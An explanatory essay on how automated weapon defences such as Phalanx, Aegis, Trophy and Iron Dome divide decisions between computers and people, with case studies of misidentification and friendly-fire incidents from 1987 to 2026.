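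Phalanx combines two radars, a computer and a six-barrelled 20 mm gun in a single mounting. *Close-In Weapon System Radar*, a US Navy training text, describes its two main modes. In manual mode, the computer displays "recommend fire" and the operator fires the gun. In automatic mode, the computer selects the target, fires the gun and assesses whether the target has been destroyed, though the operator can break off the engagement with a manual override.

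NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, explains what happens in automatic mode:

1. The search radar turns 90 times a minute, so it looks in each direction every two-thirds of a second. It detects an incoming object about 18.5 km away, and the computer starts a track.
2. The computer applies three tests. The object must be getting closer, it must be able to manoeuvre to hit the ship, and its speed must lie between a lower and an upper limit. The operator can change the speed limits.
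3. The computer ranks the objects that pass, up to six at a time.
4. The tracking radar locks onto the most urgent one, and the gun opens fire once it is in range.
5. The tracking radar follows both the missile and the outgoing rounds. The computer measures the gap between them and moves the gun to close it.
6. The gun stops when the target disappears from the radar or abruptly changes speed and direction, which suggests that it has broken up. It then turns to the next target.

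According to NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx*, the version introduced in 1988 ranks targets at about 9.1 km and starts firing at 3.6 km. The slow missile in the worked example, flying at 300 m/s, covers the distance between those points in 18 seconds, and the fast one, at 1,000 m/s, covers it in 5.5 seconds. An operator has that long to overrule the computer's choice before the gun fires.

When the gun starts firing, the fast missile is 3.6 seconds from the ship. At 75 rounds a second, the gun can fire at most 270 rounds in that time, and no person could watch where they went and correct the aim.

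The three tests don't establish whether an object is friendly. According to NavWeaps, Phalanx can't read an IFF reply. A friendly jet returning to its carrier is getting closer, could hit the ship and may fly as fast as a missile, so the crew has to keep friendly aircraft away from the gun or keep the gun out of automatic mode.

A newer version, first installed in 1999, added an infrared camera. RTX, the manufacturer, claims on its page *Last line of defense* that operators can use the camera to identify targets by eye before firing. This is most useful against helicopters and small boats, which are slower than missiles and give operators more time to look.

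*PHALANX Close-In Weapon System* (2024), a brochure from the gun's maker, General Dynamics Ordnance and Tactical Systems, calls Phalanx the only deployed weapon of its kind that can do everything from searching to confirming a kill by itself. The U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021) repeats the claim. The claim is doubtful because the Dutch-designed Goalkeeper gun also runs automatically from search to kill.

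### A long service record with few shots

Phalanx has been at sea since 1980, but its combat record is limited. In a 1975 test, a prototype destroyed every missile the US Navy fired at an old destroyer. When Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles in 1987, killing 37 sailors, the ship's Phalanx was on standby and never fired. During an Iraqi missile attack in 1991, another ship's Phalanx, in automatic mode, fired at a cloud of decoys. The British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot down the incoming missile with one of its own.

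The clearest success at sea came on 30 January 2024, when the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx gun to shoot down a Houthi cruise missile in the Red Sea. American officials told CNN that the missile had come within about a mile of the ship. A missile flying at 300 m/s would cover that distance in about 5 seconds. It is unclear from their account whether the gun was in automatic mode.

The land version, C-RAM, has fired far more often. The US Army first sent it to Iraq in 2005 to protect bases from rockets and mortar shells. NavWeaps reports that a spokesman for Raytheon, the manufacturer, told Navy Times that it had defeated 105 attacks. Raytheon has an interest in reporting successes, and the count doesn't give a success rate without the number of attacks that got through.

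A mortar shell's path is unusually easy to predict because the shell has no engine and can't turn. The land version's rounds take 3.7 seconds to travel 2 km, according to NavWeaps. A shell moving at 200 m/s covers about 740 m in that time, so the gun has to aim at where the shell will be. Rounds that miss self-destruct so that they don't land on the people the gun protects.

### Aegis crews write the conditions beforehand

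Aegis connects the radars and weapons of more than 80 American warships. The U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) says its radar can track more than 100 targets while guiding missiles. Aegis covers a much larger area than Phalanx, so it encounters many more harmless aircraft, and its crews can set much more detailed conditions for firing.

They do this with "doctrine statements", which are if-then rules. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a paper for the US Naval War College, lists what the rules can refer to: a track's position, height, course, speed, assigned identity and IFF reply, and whether it is in the air, on the surface or under water. For example, a rule might have the ship engage any object that is within 30 km, below 50 m, faster than 250 m/s, heading for the ship and not answering IFF.

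Scharre, who visited the Navy's Aegis training centre, describes four settings for the system. In Manual, people carry out each step of the engagement. In Semi-Auto, the computer works out part of the firing solution, and in Auto SM it does more of the preparation, but both still require a person to act before a missile launches. In Auto-Special, Aegis fires at whatever meets the set conditions unless someone stops it. A crew can mix the settings, for example using Auto SM for aircraft and Auto-Special for cruise missiles.

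Officers and senior sailors start drafting the rules months before a deployment, using intelligence about the missiles they expect to face, and the captain approves the rules. When the ship arrives, the crew activates them with the launchers disabled to check whether any local traffic would trigger them. This process lets people make decisions calmly in advance instead of relying on reflexes during an attack.

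The launchers have a separate safeguard, the Fire Inhibit Switch. They get no power, even in Auto-Special, unless someone inserts a key and turns it. Only the captain, or the officer on watch with the captain's written authorisation, can activate the rules.

At the training centre, Scharre watched a crew in manual mode identify a simulated threat and launch a missile in well under a minute. Semi-Auto mode more than halved that time. In the worked example, the slow missile left 67 seconds before subtracting system delays, so a practised crew might stop one such missile manually. The fast missile left 14 seconds, which would be very tight even in Semi-Auto.

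Captain Pete Galluch, who ran the centre, told Scharre that manual control works well against one or two missiles. Auto-Special is for when cruise missiles arrive from several directions while a watch of only ten or twelve people may also have to direct fighters, fight off patrol boats and launch a helicopter. Otherwise, Galluch was comfortable sailing for months with no automatic rules active, as long as they were tested and ready.

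Montgomery reports that the Navy normally makes the automated process stop for a human decision before firing. The operators she interviewed didn't trust Aegis to fire by itself, partly because they didn't understand how its rules interacted. For example, one rule might label any track without an IFF reply as hostile, and another might tell Aegis to fire at hostile tracks below 100 m. Each may seem reasonable alone, but together they would make Aegis fire at a low-flying friendly helicopter with a broken IFF set.

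Operators also worried about false contacts near coasts and in turbulent air. Montgomery still thinks relying on the human break is becoming more dangerous as supersonic missiles spread. She opens with a fictional destroyer whose crew has less than 5 seconds between the general alarm and impact.

American ships without Aegis can use the Ship Self-Defense System, whose engineers did the calculation for the 20-second attack described earlier. According to the Navy training text, the system can either recommend a response or, in automatic mode, fire weapons, jam an incoming missile's radar and launch decoys. A navy could automate only the jamming and decoys. Launching a decoy by mistake wastes some equipment and may cause confusion, but it doesn't carry the risk of shooting down an airliner.

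### Trophy protects a few metres around a tank

Trophy is an Israeli system that protects armoured vehicles from rockets and guided missiles. Israel has used it on its Merkava Mk 4 tanks since 2011, according to Lappin's *Rafael announces Trophy APS upgrade to counter higher threats*. Four radar antennas around the turret cover every direction. When they detect a projectile, a computer classifies it, calculates its path and alerts the crew. If the projectile is going to hit the tank, one of two rotating launchers turns towards it and fires. The War Zone's *Trophy armored vehicle protection system gains new ability to defeat drones* explains that Trophy's projectiles destroy or disrupt the threat by force of impact.

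SlashGear's *Tank Trophy System Explained* says the tank's crew sees the threat on a display but doesn't need to fire Trophy themselves. Against a rocket fired from close range, the display can only show them what has just happened. They can switch Trophy on or off beforehand, and they have to keep their own infantry away from the launchers.

Israel's military reported Trophy's first combat interception near Gaza on 1 March 2011. No crew could approve a shot in time to stop a rocket at close range, so such interceptions are the clearest successful uses of an automatic mode in combat.

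*TROPHY*, a page from the American supplier Leonardo DRS, claims that the system engages only threats that endanger the vehicle. That is plausible, because a straight path from a nearby launcher is easy to project. Trophy destroys the rocket automatically and also locates the shooter. Shooting back is a separate decision, and it could kill a person who may be standing among civilians.

Trophy's designers built it to stop anti-tank rockets and missiles, which left a gap when small drones later began attacking tanks from above. Lappin reports that the manufacturer, Rafael, has upgraded it to stop drones and missiles that dive onto the roof. Drones can be slow and hover, so they are harder than rockets to tell apart from birds or friendly drones.

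### Iron Dome predicts where a rocket will land

Iron Dome can hold fire on rockets heading for empty ground because an unguided rocket follows a predictable arc once its engine burns out. Ignoring air resistance, the calculation is:

time left = (climb rate + √(climb rate² + 2 × 9.81 × height)) ÷ 9.81

distance to impact = horizontal speed × time left

Suppose the radar measures a rocket at a height of 1,500 m, climbing at 200 m/s and moving forward at 150 m/s. It will land in about 47 seconds, about 7.1 km farther on. If both speeds are actually 2 m/s higher, it will land about 150 m beyond that point. The defenders therefore need a margin around each town, and the radar has to keep updating its estimate.

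Operators set which areas to defend. The computer compares each rocket's predicted impact point with those areas and recommends an interception if the rocket threatens one of them. In most published accounts, an operator then approves the launch, but some describe a mode that needs no approval.

Israel's military counted 1,506 rockets fired from Gaza in November 2012. It said 152 failed at launch, 875 fell in open areas, 58 hit built-up areas and Iron Dome intercepted 421. If all 421 would otherwise have hit built-up areas, Iron Dome stopped 88% of the rockets that threatened those areas while firing at just over a quarter of the total.

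Theodore Postol, a missile expert at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, disputed this record. He argued from videos that Iron Dome destroyed at most about a tenth of the warheads, because many interceptors approached from the wrong angle. An interceptor can hit a rocket without destroying its warhead, and low casualties don't settle the dispute because Israelis also had sirens and shelters. But the dispute is about how well the interceptors worked, and neither side's figures are evidence that the computer was bad at predicting where rockets would land.

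The four systems leave people quite different roles:

| System | What people set beforehand | Must a person approve each shot? | How a person can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx in automatic mode | Speed limits and mode | No | Manual override, with seconds to use it |
| Aegis in Auto-Special | Detailed rules for each kind of threat | No | Intervene, or cut power to the launchers |
| Trophy | Whether it is on | No | Switch it off before an attack |
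| Iron Dome | Which areas to defend | Yes in most accounts | Withhold approval |

### Which mode did crews use in the Red Sea?

The Red Sea fighting of 2023 to 2025 was the largest combat test of Aegis so far. More than 30 American surface warships took part in sustained combat, according to a Navy officer quoted in The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The US military said that on 9 January 2024, carrier jets and four American and British warships shot down 18 drones, two cruise missiles and a ballistic missile launched in one attack.

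In January 2025, Vice Admiral Brendan McLane, who commanded the Navy's surface forces, said the ships had fired about 200 long-range SM-2 and SM-6 missiles, about 20 missiles of other types and 160 shells from their main guns. These figures don't include how many targets the ships destroyed.

The published totals don't show which mode crews used either. The captains who said they had 9 to 15 seconds were describing decisions they made themselves. The Navy's inquiry into the Gettysburg's mistaken shots at friendly jets in December 2024 also attributed them to the captain's decision, not to an automatic mode. In the best-documented engagements, therefore, a computer found the tracks and prepared the shot, and a person decided whether to fire. Some crews may have used Auto-Special during other attacks.

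The evidence from the 2026 war with Iran has the same problem. Governments' totals of missiles and drones shot down combine several weapons and don't show which shots a person approved. Only records from individual ships and batteries could show that. Until those records are public, a high interception rate is evidence that the defences worked, but not that they worked because nobody had to approve the shots.

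### Interceptor drones have minutes, but steering is hard

Since 2025, Ukraine has increasingly used small, cheap drones to ram or blow up Russia's long-range attack drones, many of which are based on the Iranian Shahed. Iran launched Shaheds at Gulf states in 2026. Interceptor drones are attractive mainly because they are cheaper than missiles, which can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more each.

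A Shahed flies at about 185 km/h. An interceptor flying at 300 km/h, starting 5 km behind it, needs more than two and a half minutes to catch up. That gives a person time to look at the target through the camera, check with the air-defence network and call off the attack.

Steering is harder in the last second. If the interceptor approaches head-on, the two drones close at about 135 m/s. With the 220-millisecond delay measured in drone racers, they get about 30 m closer before the pilot reacts, not counting any radio delay. Onboard software can make the final steering corrections much faster, and a person can still choose the target.

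Automated gun turrets have less time to react because their range is short. Ukraine's Sky Sentinel turret uses radar to find drones and software to aim a machine gun. Its developers said in 2025 that a prototype had shot down several Shahed drones, but they didn't say how many got past. Shaheds are fairly distinctive targets because they are loud, propeller-driven and have a familiar shape. But Ukraine also flies many drones of its own, and a turret near an airport would have to avoid light aircraft too.

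### Steering onto a target or choosing it

The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) distinguishes the tasks that software can take over in an engagement, including finding and identifying possible targets, ranking them, timing the shot and homing in on a target already selected. A weapon can do the homing without doing any of the other tasks.

Drones that guide themselves over the last stretch usually steer towards a target that a person has chosen. A Ukrainian operator flies the drone towards a vehicle, marks it on the video and hands over control. The software compares each new picture with the last and steers to keep the vehicle in the centre. The drone can then hit it even if jamming cuts the radio link, which often happens near the ground.

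Autonomous navigation may make drone attacks much more successful. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, reported in 2025 that it raised the success rate of Ukrainian attacks from 10–20% to around 70–80%, mainly because the drone no longer depends on the radio link and the operator's steady hand. The estimate is little evidence of whether software can tell a military truck from a civilian one, because the operator has already made that distinction.

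The US directive on autonomous weapons, as Montgomery quotes it, makes a similar distinction. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets or specific groups of targets that a person has selected, while an autonomous one can select and engage targets without further human input. These definitions may change, since CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update.

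A software change alone can let the drone choose its own target. If the marked truck disappears behind a building and the drone attacks the next truck that comes out, the software has chosen the target. It also chooses the target if an operator draws a box on a map and tells the drone to hit any tank inside it, though the operator has limited the choice. A drone that gives up when it loses the marked truck leaves the choice with the person, but more of its attacks fail.

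Even when a person chooses the target, that choice can become outdated before the weapon arrives. A drone flying at 20 m/s takes 25 seconds to reach a target 500 m away. If a bus pulls up beside the targeted truck in that time and the link is down, the operator can't call off the attack.

### Why missile defence is easier to automate

Automatic defence has worked best when five conditions hold. The weapon fires at a narrow class of target, such as anti-tank rockets. The target has a distinctive signature, such as its speed, path or shape. There is too little time for a person to add much. The weapon defends a limited area, so an object's path indicates whether it is dangerous. Finally, few friendly or civilian objects look like the target.

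These conditions weaken as the same method moves to other targets:

| Condition | Rocket fired at a tank | Missile skimming the open sea | Crewed aircraft near a busy coast | Person on the ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow class of target | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Distinctive signature | Yes | Usually | Often not | No |
| Short window | Under a second | Seconds to a minute | Often minutes | Varies, with seconds in a close fight |
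| Small defended area | Around the vehicle | Around the ship | Often large | Often none, if the weapon is attacking |
| Few harmless lookalikes | Yes | Usually | No | No |

A crewed aircraft's signature doesn't reliably show whether it is attacking. A bomber can fly at an airliner's speed and height, and heading towards a ship isn't evidence of an attack if the ship is under an air route. Intent also matters with aircraft, which may be lost, damaged or coming in to land. A missile defence doesn't have to account for intent, because an anti-ship missile flying at the ship has no innocent purpose.

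Crowded airspace makes even a very reliable rule for automatic fire dangerous. Suppose a friendly aircraft has a 1 in 10,000 chance of meeting all of a ship's conditions for automatic fire each time it comes near. In open ocean, with one such visit every ten days, the ship would shoot at a friendly aircraft about once in 270 years. Beside a carrier with 100 flights a day, it would do so about once every 100 days. Testing the rule in open ocean would therefore make it look much safer than it is near a carrier.

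Safe flight corridors and IFF sets reduce that risk, but only if pilots follow the corridors and the sets work. A crew can also reserve automatic mode for when it expects a large raid and has moved its own aircraft away, which is roughly how Galluch intended to use Auto-Special.

Almost none of the conditions hold for people on the ground. Soldiers and civilians move at the same speed, and a rifle can look like a tool. A soldier who is wounded or surrendering is no longer a lawful target, although he may look much as he did a minute before. Someone's course towards a checkpoint doesn't establish that he intends to attack it.

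Recognising people or vehicles usually requires a camera and a trained neural network, which can fail in ways that a simple speed threshold can't. In 2018, Scharre described meaningless patterns that networks identified as starfish or cheetahs with more than 99% confidence. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), which argues for a legal minimum of human involvement, still lists being vulnerable to deliberate deception as a weakness of current AI. It also argues that autonomy is most useful where people are least able to stop a mistake, such as when a drone's radio link is jammed.

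Scharre suggests judging a weapon by both how often it fails and how much damage it could do before a person can step in. A Phalanx reaches only a few kilometres and carries 1,550 rounds, which last about 21 seconds at its fastest firing rate. Trophy's projectiles are dangerous mainly to people close to the tank. An armed drone that searches a whole city for people could make a mistake far from anyone who would notice.

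## What has happened when a threat was misidentified?

In May 1987, the crew of the American frigate USS Stark held fire on an approaching jet, which then hit the ship with missiles and killed 37 sailors. Fourteen months later, the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an approaching airliner for a threat and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Both incidents happened in the Persian Gulf region during the Iran-Iraq War, and both crews had minutes to decide whether to fire.

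### Stark held fire and the Vincennes did not

Stark's own radar picked up the Iraqi jet about ten minutes before the first missile hit. Iraqi pilots often attacked tankers trading with Iran but had never attacked an American warship, so Stark's officers expected the jet to fly past. They had identified the aircraft correctly but misjudged what its pilot would do. Iraq later said the pilot had mistaken the frigate for an Iranian tanker.

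A receiver on the ship did give a warning when it picked up the jet's radar locking on. The pilot fired his first missile from about 40 km away, and it took a little over two minutes to arrive. Stark's radars didn't detect it, and a lookout saw it only seconds before it struck. The crew had asked the pilot by radio to identify himself, but only at about the time he was firing. The crew launched no decoys and left Phalanx on standby.

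Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, who led the Navy's inquiry, blamed the captain and the officer in charge of the ship's weapons. The rules of engagement had allowed them to warn the pilot earlier and to defend the ship without waiting for him to shoot. Switching on the Phalanx gun might not have been enough, because it was at the stern and the missiles came from ahead. The ship would probably have had to turn to give the gun a clear shot.

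On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was in a gun battle with Iranian boats when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The flight lasted about seven minutes. The captain of the Vincennes, Will Rogers, had roughly 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire two missiles at the plane.

The ship's Aegis system recorded that the aircraft was sending a civilian IFF code and climbing steadily, and that it had reached about 3,700 m when the ship fired. But crew members told Rogers that it was an Iranian F-14 fighter, descending and speeding up.

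The Navy's inquiry, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, traced how the crew came to mistake the airliner for an F-14. The operator checking the IFF reply had probably left his equipment pointed at the airport, where it picked up a military aircraft on the ground. A sailor looked for the flight in an airline timetable but missed it; the airliner had left 27 minutes late. Once the crew had heard "F-14", they interpreted later information to fit that belief. Fogarty thought stress and an unconscious distortion of the data had probably played a major part.

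The displays made the mistake easier to make. Aegis's large screens didn't show height, so an operator had to read a number off a small display and compare several readings to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. In a 1992 thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, Kristen Dotterway described another possible source of confusion. Aegis had changed the airliner's track number during the approach and given the old number to a distant aircraft that was descending. Anyone who asked about the old number would have received accurate data about the distant aircraft instead of the airliner.

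David Carlson, who commanded the nearby frigate USS Sides, tracked the same airliner and concluded that it was no threat. Unlike Carlson, Rogers was in a gun battle, which may explain much of the difference in their judgments. Rogers's crew also knew that Stark had recently failed to respond to a real threat, which gave them a reason to fire on weaker evidence.

### Patriot shot down two friendly jets in 2003

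Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both men on board.

According to the British inquiry, Patriot's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The software's criteria were broad because they covered such missiles worldwide, not only those Iraq might have. The Tornado sent no IFF reply, probably because its set had failed without the crew knowing. The battery had no direct link to its headquarters because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

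The Patriot crew believed it was under attack, had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence. Its training had focused on recognising threats rather than spotting false alarms. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

A day later, another Patriot system misidentified an American F-16 as hostile and locked its radar onto the jet. The pilot mistook the radar for an enemy one and fired a missile that damaged it.

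On 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. According to Scharre, the Army had responded to the loss of the Tornado by keeping launchers on standby, so that a person had to act before anything could fire. The software remained in automatic mode against ballistic missiles. When false tracks of a ballistic missile appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" to prepare for a possible shot. Nobody gave an order to fire, but because the software was still in automatic mode, the system fired once the launchers were ready.

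The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in a report released in 2005. It found that identification friend or foe (IFF) systems had worked poorly, that units shared too little information, and that Patriot's largely automatic operation had been designed for heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, however, Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. Operators had also learned to trust the software.

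As with the ship off a busy coast, rare errors made up a large share of engagements. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, about one per 20,000 sorties, but these shootdowns made up 18% of its 11 engagements.

### Flight 752 and a launcher that had lost its bearings

Minutes after Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 left Tehran on 8 January 2020, an Iranian crew shot it down, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had fired ballistic missiles at bases housing American troops in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected retaliation. The crew operated a Tor, a Russian-made launcher that carries its own radar.

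Iran's accident investigators reported in 2021 that the crew had moved the launcher and failed to realign it, so its compass bearings were off by more than 100 degrees. An airliner climbing away from the airport therefore seemed to be approaching Tehran from the south-west. The operator reported the object to his command centre, got no answer and fired about 45 seconds after detecting it. He fired a second missile half a minute later. The investigators said that procedure forbade him to fire without approval.

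The launcher's other measurements should have raised doubts. The airliner was flying at about 140 m/s and climbing through 2,400 m, whereas a typical subsonic cruise missile flies at 240 m/s or more and stays low. A Canadian government team found no evidence that the shootdown was premeditated, but it held Iran's civil and military authorities responsible, partly because they had left the airspace open to airliners on a night when they expected an attack.

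### Two accidents with Phalanx

In 1991, the Phalanx gun on the frigate USS Jarrett fired automatically at decoys launched by the battleship USS Missouri. Four rounds hit the Missouri, but nobody was badly hurt. The gun's tests of course and speed could not identify a cloud of metal strips or the friendly ship behind it.

In June 1996, during an exercise in the Pacific, the Japanese destroyer Yugiri's Phalanx gun shot down an American A-6 attack aircraft that was towing a practice target. Both crew members ejected and survived. Once released to fire, the gun could not distinguish the aircraft from the target. Investigators blamed an officer for ordering fire before the A-6 had left the gun's engagement area.

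### USS Gettysburg

On the night of 21 to 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two SM-2 missiles at American jets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed an F/A-18F that had been refuelling other aircraft, and its two crew members ejected. The other narrowly missed a second jet.

The carrier Truman and its escorts faced a real threat that night. They shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, according to an American official cited in The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*. Houthi forces had tried to attack Navy ships and aircraft more than 200 times since October 2023, according to Navy investigation findings reported by Air Force Times.

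#### Before the shots

The Gettysburg commanded the strike group's air defence but had hardly worked with the group. The War Zone, citing the investigation, reported that it had sailed with the other ships on only 7 of the previous 45 days and had rejoined them in the Red Sea three days before the shooting. A strike group official told investigators that the crews had never had the chance to learn by trial and error.

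That day the carrier launched its first strikes on Houthi targets, which the Gettysburg's crew had not helped plan. The air-defence commander had not fully approved the air wing's plan for defending the group, and not every unit had received it.

Two systems should have shown the cruiser's crew which aircraft were American. One was Link 16, a data network over which friendly aircraft and ships report their position and identity. It had been unreliable for weeks, and after the strikes began it went down for about three hours, until a little after 9 p.m. GMT. The other, the ship's IFF equipment, failed intermittently. It sometimes displayed old replies, left out replies in the newest military code, or failed to match a reply to the radar data that the ships shared.

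The sailors on watch didn't know that IFF was failing. Investigators blamed an "expectation and false belief" that both systems were working. The sailors therefore had no reason to disregard a missing reply, as a crew that knew its IFF was broken would.

Some invented numbers show how much that matters. Suppose that 5 in 100 tracks are hostile, that hostile objects never send a friendly reply, and that the crew thinks 1% of friendly aircraft fail to show one. A missing reply is 100 times as likely from a hostile object as from a friendly one, and it raises the chance that the track is hostile from 5% to 84%. If a fault on the ship actually hides 30% of friendly replies, the correct figure is only 15%, so the crew would greatly overestimate the threat even if it reasoned correctly from what it had been told.

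Other sources of information were weak too. The cruiser had reduced its main radar's coverage so that a helicopter could land on board, and restored it only shortly before firing. The radar on the Hawkeye, an aircraft that monitors the sky for the group, was having problems.

The Houthis struck back sooner than the crew expected, so commanders reassigned some of the returning strike jets to defend the group against drones and missiles. The Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, told investigators that this surprised him, and he called his superiors to object. Later, as the aircraft flew back to the carrier, some radio messages went unacknowledged, and people on the cruiser came to believe that every friendly jet had landed.

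#### Five minutes without an order

At least two jets were still in the air. They were labeled "unknown" instead of "friendly" on the cruiser's system, and the crew then mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles. The Gettysburg fired at both between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. GMT.

The crew of the first jet watched the missile rise and assumed it was meant for a drone. When it turned towards them, they ejected. The second jet's crew saw the explosion, then another missile heading towards them. The pilot lit his afterburners, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind. The cruiser also targeted a third jet but did not fire on it.

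By then, the group's staff had correct information. At 11:25, the staff's lawyer noticed the blue symbols for friendly tracks on what others had identified as a missile. Someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Yet according to the investigation, as quoted by Air Force Times, the officer running the group's watch gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. Others called for a ceasefire, but people on the cruiser either didn't hear the calls or ignored them.

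The delay apparently didn't lead to the loss of any more aircraft, because the ship had fired its last missile within a minute or so. But an immediate order might have come in time to prevent the second shot, and nothing outside the cruiser would have stopped it from firing a third missile at the third jet.

#### What the inquiry blamed

The investigation concluded that Hodges's decision to shoot was "wrong when measured against the totality of information available" to him and "neither responsible nor prudent". The Navy had removed him from command in January 2025.

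It also spread the blame more widely. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists too little training together, a lack of cohesion in the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup is the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague or superior is about to make a mistake. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess how much risk had built up in the group.

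The IFF fault extended beyond the Gettysburg. A Navy officer told reporters that the problem ran "across the board", and another said the service had since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

That finding suggests the fault was not the whole explanation. Many of the other American warships in the Red Sea presumably had the same weakness, yet the Gettysburg is the only one known to have shot down a friendly jet. The broken equipment probably became so dangerous only in combination with the missed training, the sudden change of plan and the belief that everyone had landed.

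### Three F-15s over Kuwait

On the morning of 2 March 2026, the third day of the American war with Iran, three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) said that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake, during an attack by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones.

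Many observers first assumed that a ground-based missile system was responsible. The Wall Street Journal, citing three people familiar with early reports, then reported that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had fired three missiles. Ukrainska Pravda's *Kuwaiti pilot accidentally downs three US F-15s over Kuwait* (2026) quotes the Journal as attributing that detail to one of the three, a US official. CENTCOM's phrase "air defences" could include a fighter on patrol, so its account is compatible with the Journal's.

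Two other outlets support parts of the Journal's account. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported from its own sources that at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 was suspected in the shootdown. The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) couldn't confirm the account but found the damage to one jet more typical of a small air-to-air missile. Janes, the defence publisher, said the claim that one aircraft shot down all three jets was uncorroborated.

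An unauthenticated video seems to show a Kuwaiti F/A-18 close behind one of the F-15Es. In The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026), a former F/A-18 pilot said he had "no idea how someone could make this mistake". He could imagine one accidental launch but not three. He suggested that a ground controller might have directed the Kuwaiti pilot to the wrong aircraft, and that the pilot then saw what he wanted to see, but he found even this barely plausible.

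Pilots can misidentify an aircraft even when they can see it. In 1994, two American F-15 pilots looked at two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi helicopters and shot them down, killing 26 people.

Kuwaiti forces had reason to be nervous. An Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at a port in Kuwait, a day before the shootdown according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, or shortly before it according to the Journal. That same week, a Qatari fighter shot down two Iranian bombers heading for an air base.

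Accounts of the F-15s' mission conflict. Sandboxx's *American F-15 pilot was shot down twice during Operation Epic Fury* relays the journalist Sean Naylor's reporting that they were defending Kuwait against drones. Iranian pilots who claimed that their own raid had caused the confusion said the F-15s were on their way to Iran. It is also unclear whether the F-15s had their IFF sets switched on.

The military has not published a cause. Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, wrote in late September that public information still didn't fully explain the misidentification. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, lists four F-15Es destroyed in the war and attributes three of those losses to friendly fire, without further explanation.

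An American F-16 that went down off Oman on 4 December 2026 may also have been hit by friendly fire. Gordon (2026) reported in *Friendly Fire Believed Responsible for Downed F-16 Near Iran* that people familiar with the initial review believed another American fighter had hit it. The pilot survived. CENTCOM said it was still investigating.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Time to decide | What the machine showed | What the crew believed | Who or what fired | What the inquiry blamed |
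|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stark, 1987 | About 10 minutes | Iraqi jet approaching; radar lock | The jet would fly past | Nobody | Captain and weapons officer |
| Vincennes, 1988 | Under 4 minutes for the captain | Climbing aircraft with a civilian code | Descending F-14 | Crew | Stress, expectation, misread data |
| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | About a minute | Anti-radiation missile (wrong) | The same | Crew | Broad criteria, IFF, training, poor communications |
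| Patriot and F/A-18, 2003 | Seconds to minutes | Ballistic missile (false track) | A missile might be coming | Automatic mode | IFF, poor sharing of data, reliance on automation |
| Flight 752, 2020 | About 45 seconds | Wrong bearing | Cruise missile | Operator | Misaligned launcher, firing without approval |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Probably a minute or so, had they been missiles | "Unknown" tracks | Anti-ship missiles | Captain's decision | Captain, faulty systems, lack of joint training |
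| Kuwait, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Reportedly an F/A-18 pilot | No published findings |

We can't work out from these cases how often crews misidentify threats. Armed forces investigate when a friendly aircraft or an airliner is shot down, but they seldom publish an inquiry into a correct shot, and there may be no record when a crew rightly holds fire. In the Red Sea, American ships had fired about 200 long-range missiles by January 2025, and two of them, or about 1%, are known to have gone towards friendly jets. That percentage isn't an error rate per target, because ships often fire more than one missile at each target.

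The same selection problem affects findings about causes. Investigators look for faults after a disaster and usually find some, such as a broken radio or a skipped briefing. Those faults may be almost as common when nothing goes wrong. To know which ones matter most, investigators would also have to examine a sample of uneventful operations.

### Would more time have prevented these mistakes?

More time would probably have saved the Tornado, since its changing path would have corrected the computer's label. More time might well have saved flight 752 too, if the command centre had answered or the airliner had kept climbing. On the Gettysburg, a pause after the first missile would have left time for the radio call to arrive.

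In all three cases, though, the crew thought it had a deadline only because somebody had mistaken a friendly jet or an airliner for a missile. Had the crew identified the aircraft correctly, it would have known that nothing was about to hit it. Telling crews to take longer when they can is therefore weak advice, because a crew that has made this mistake believes it can't.

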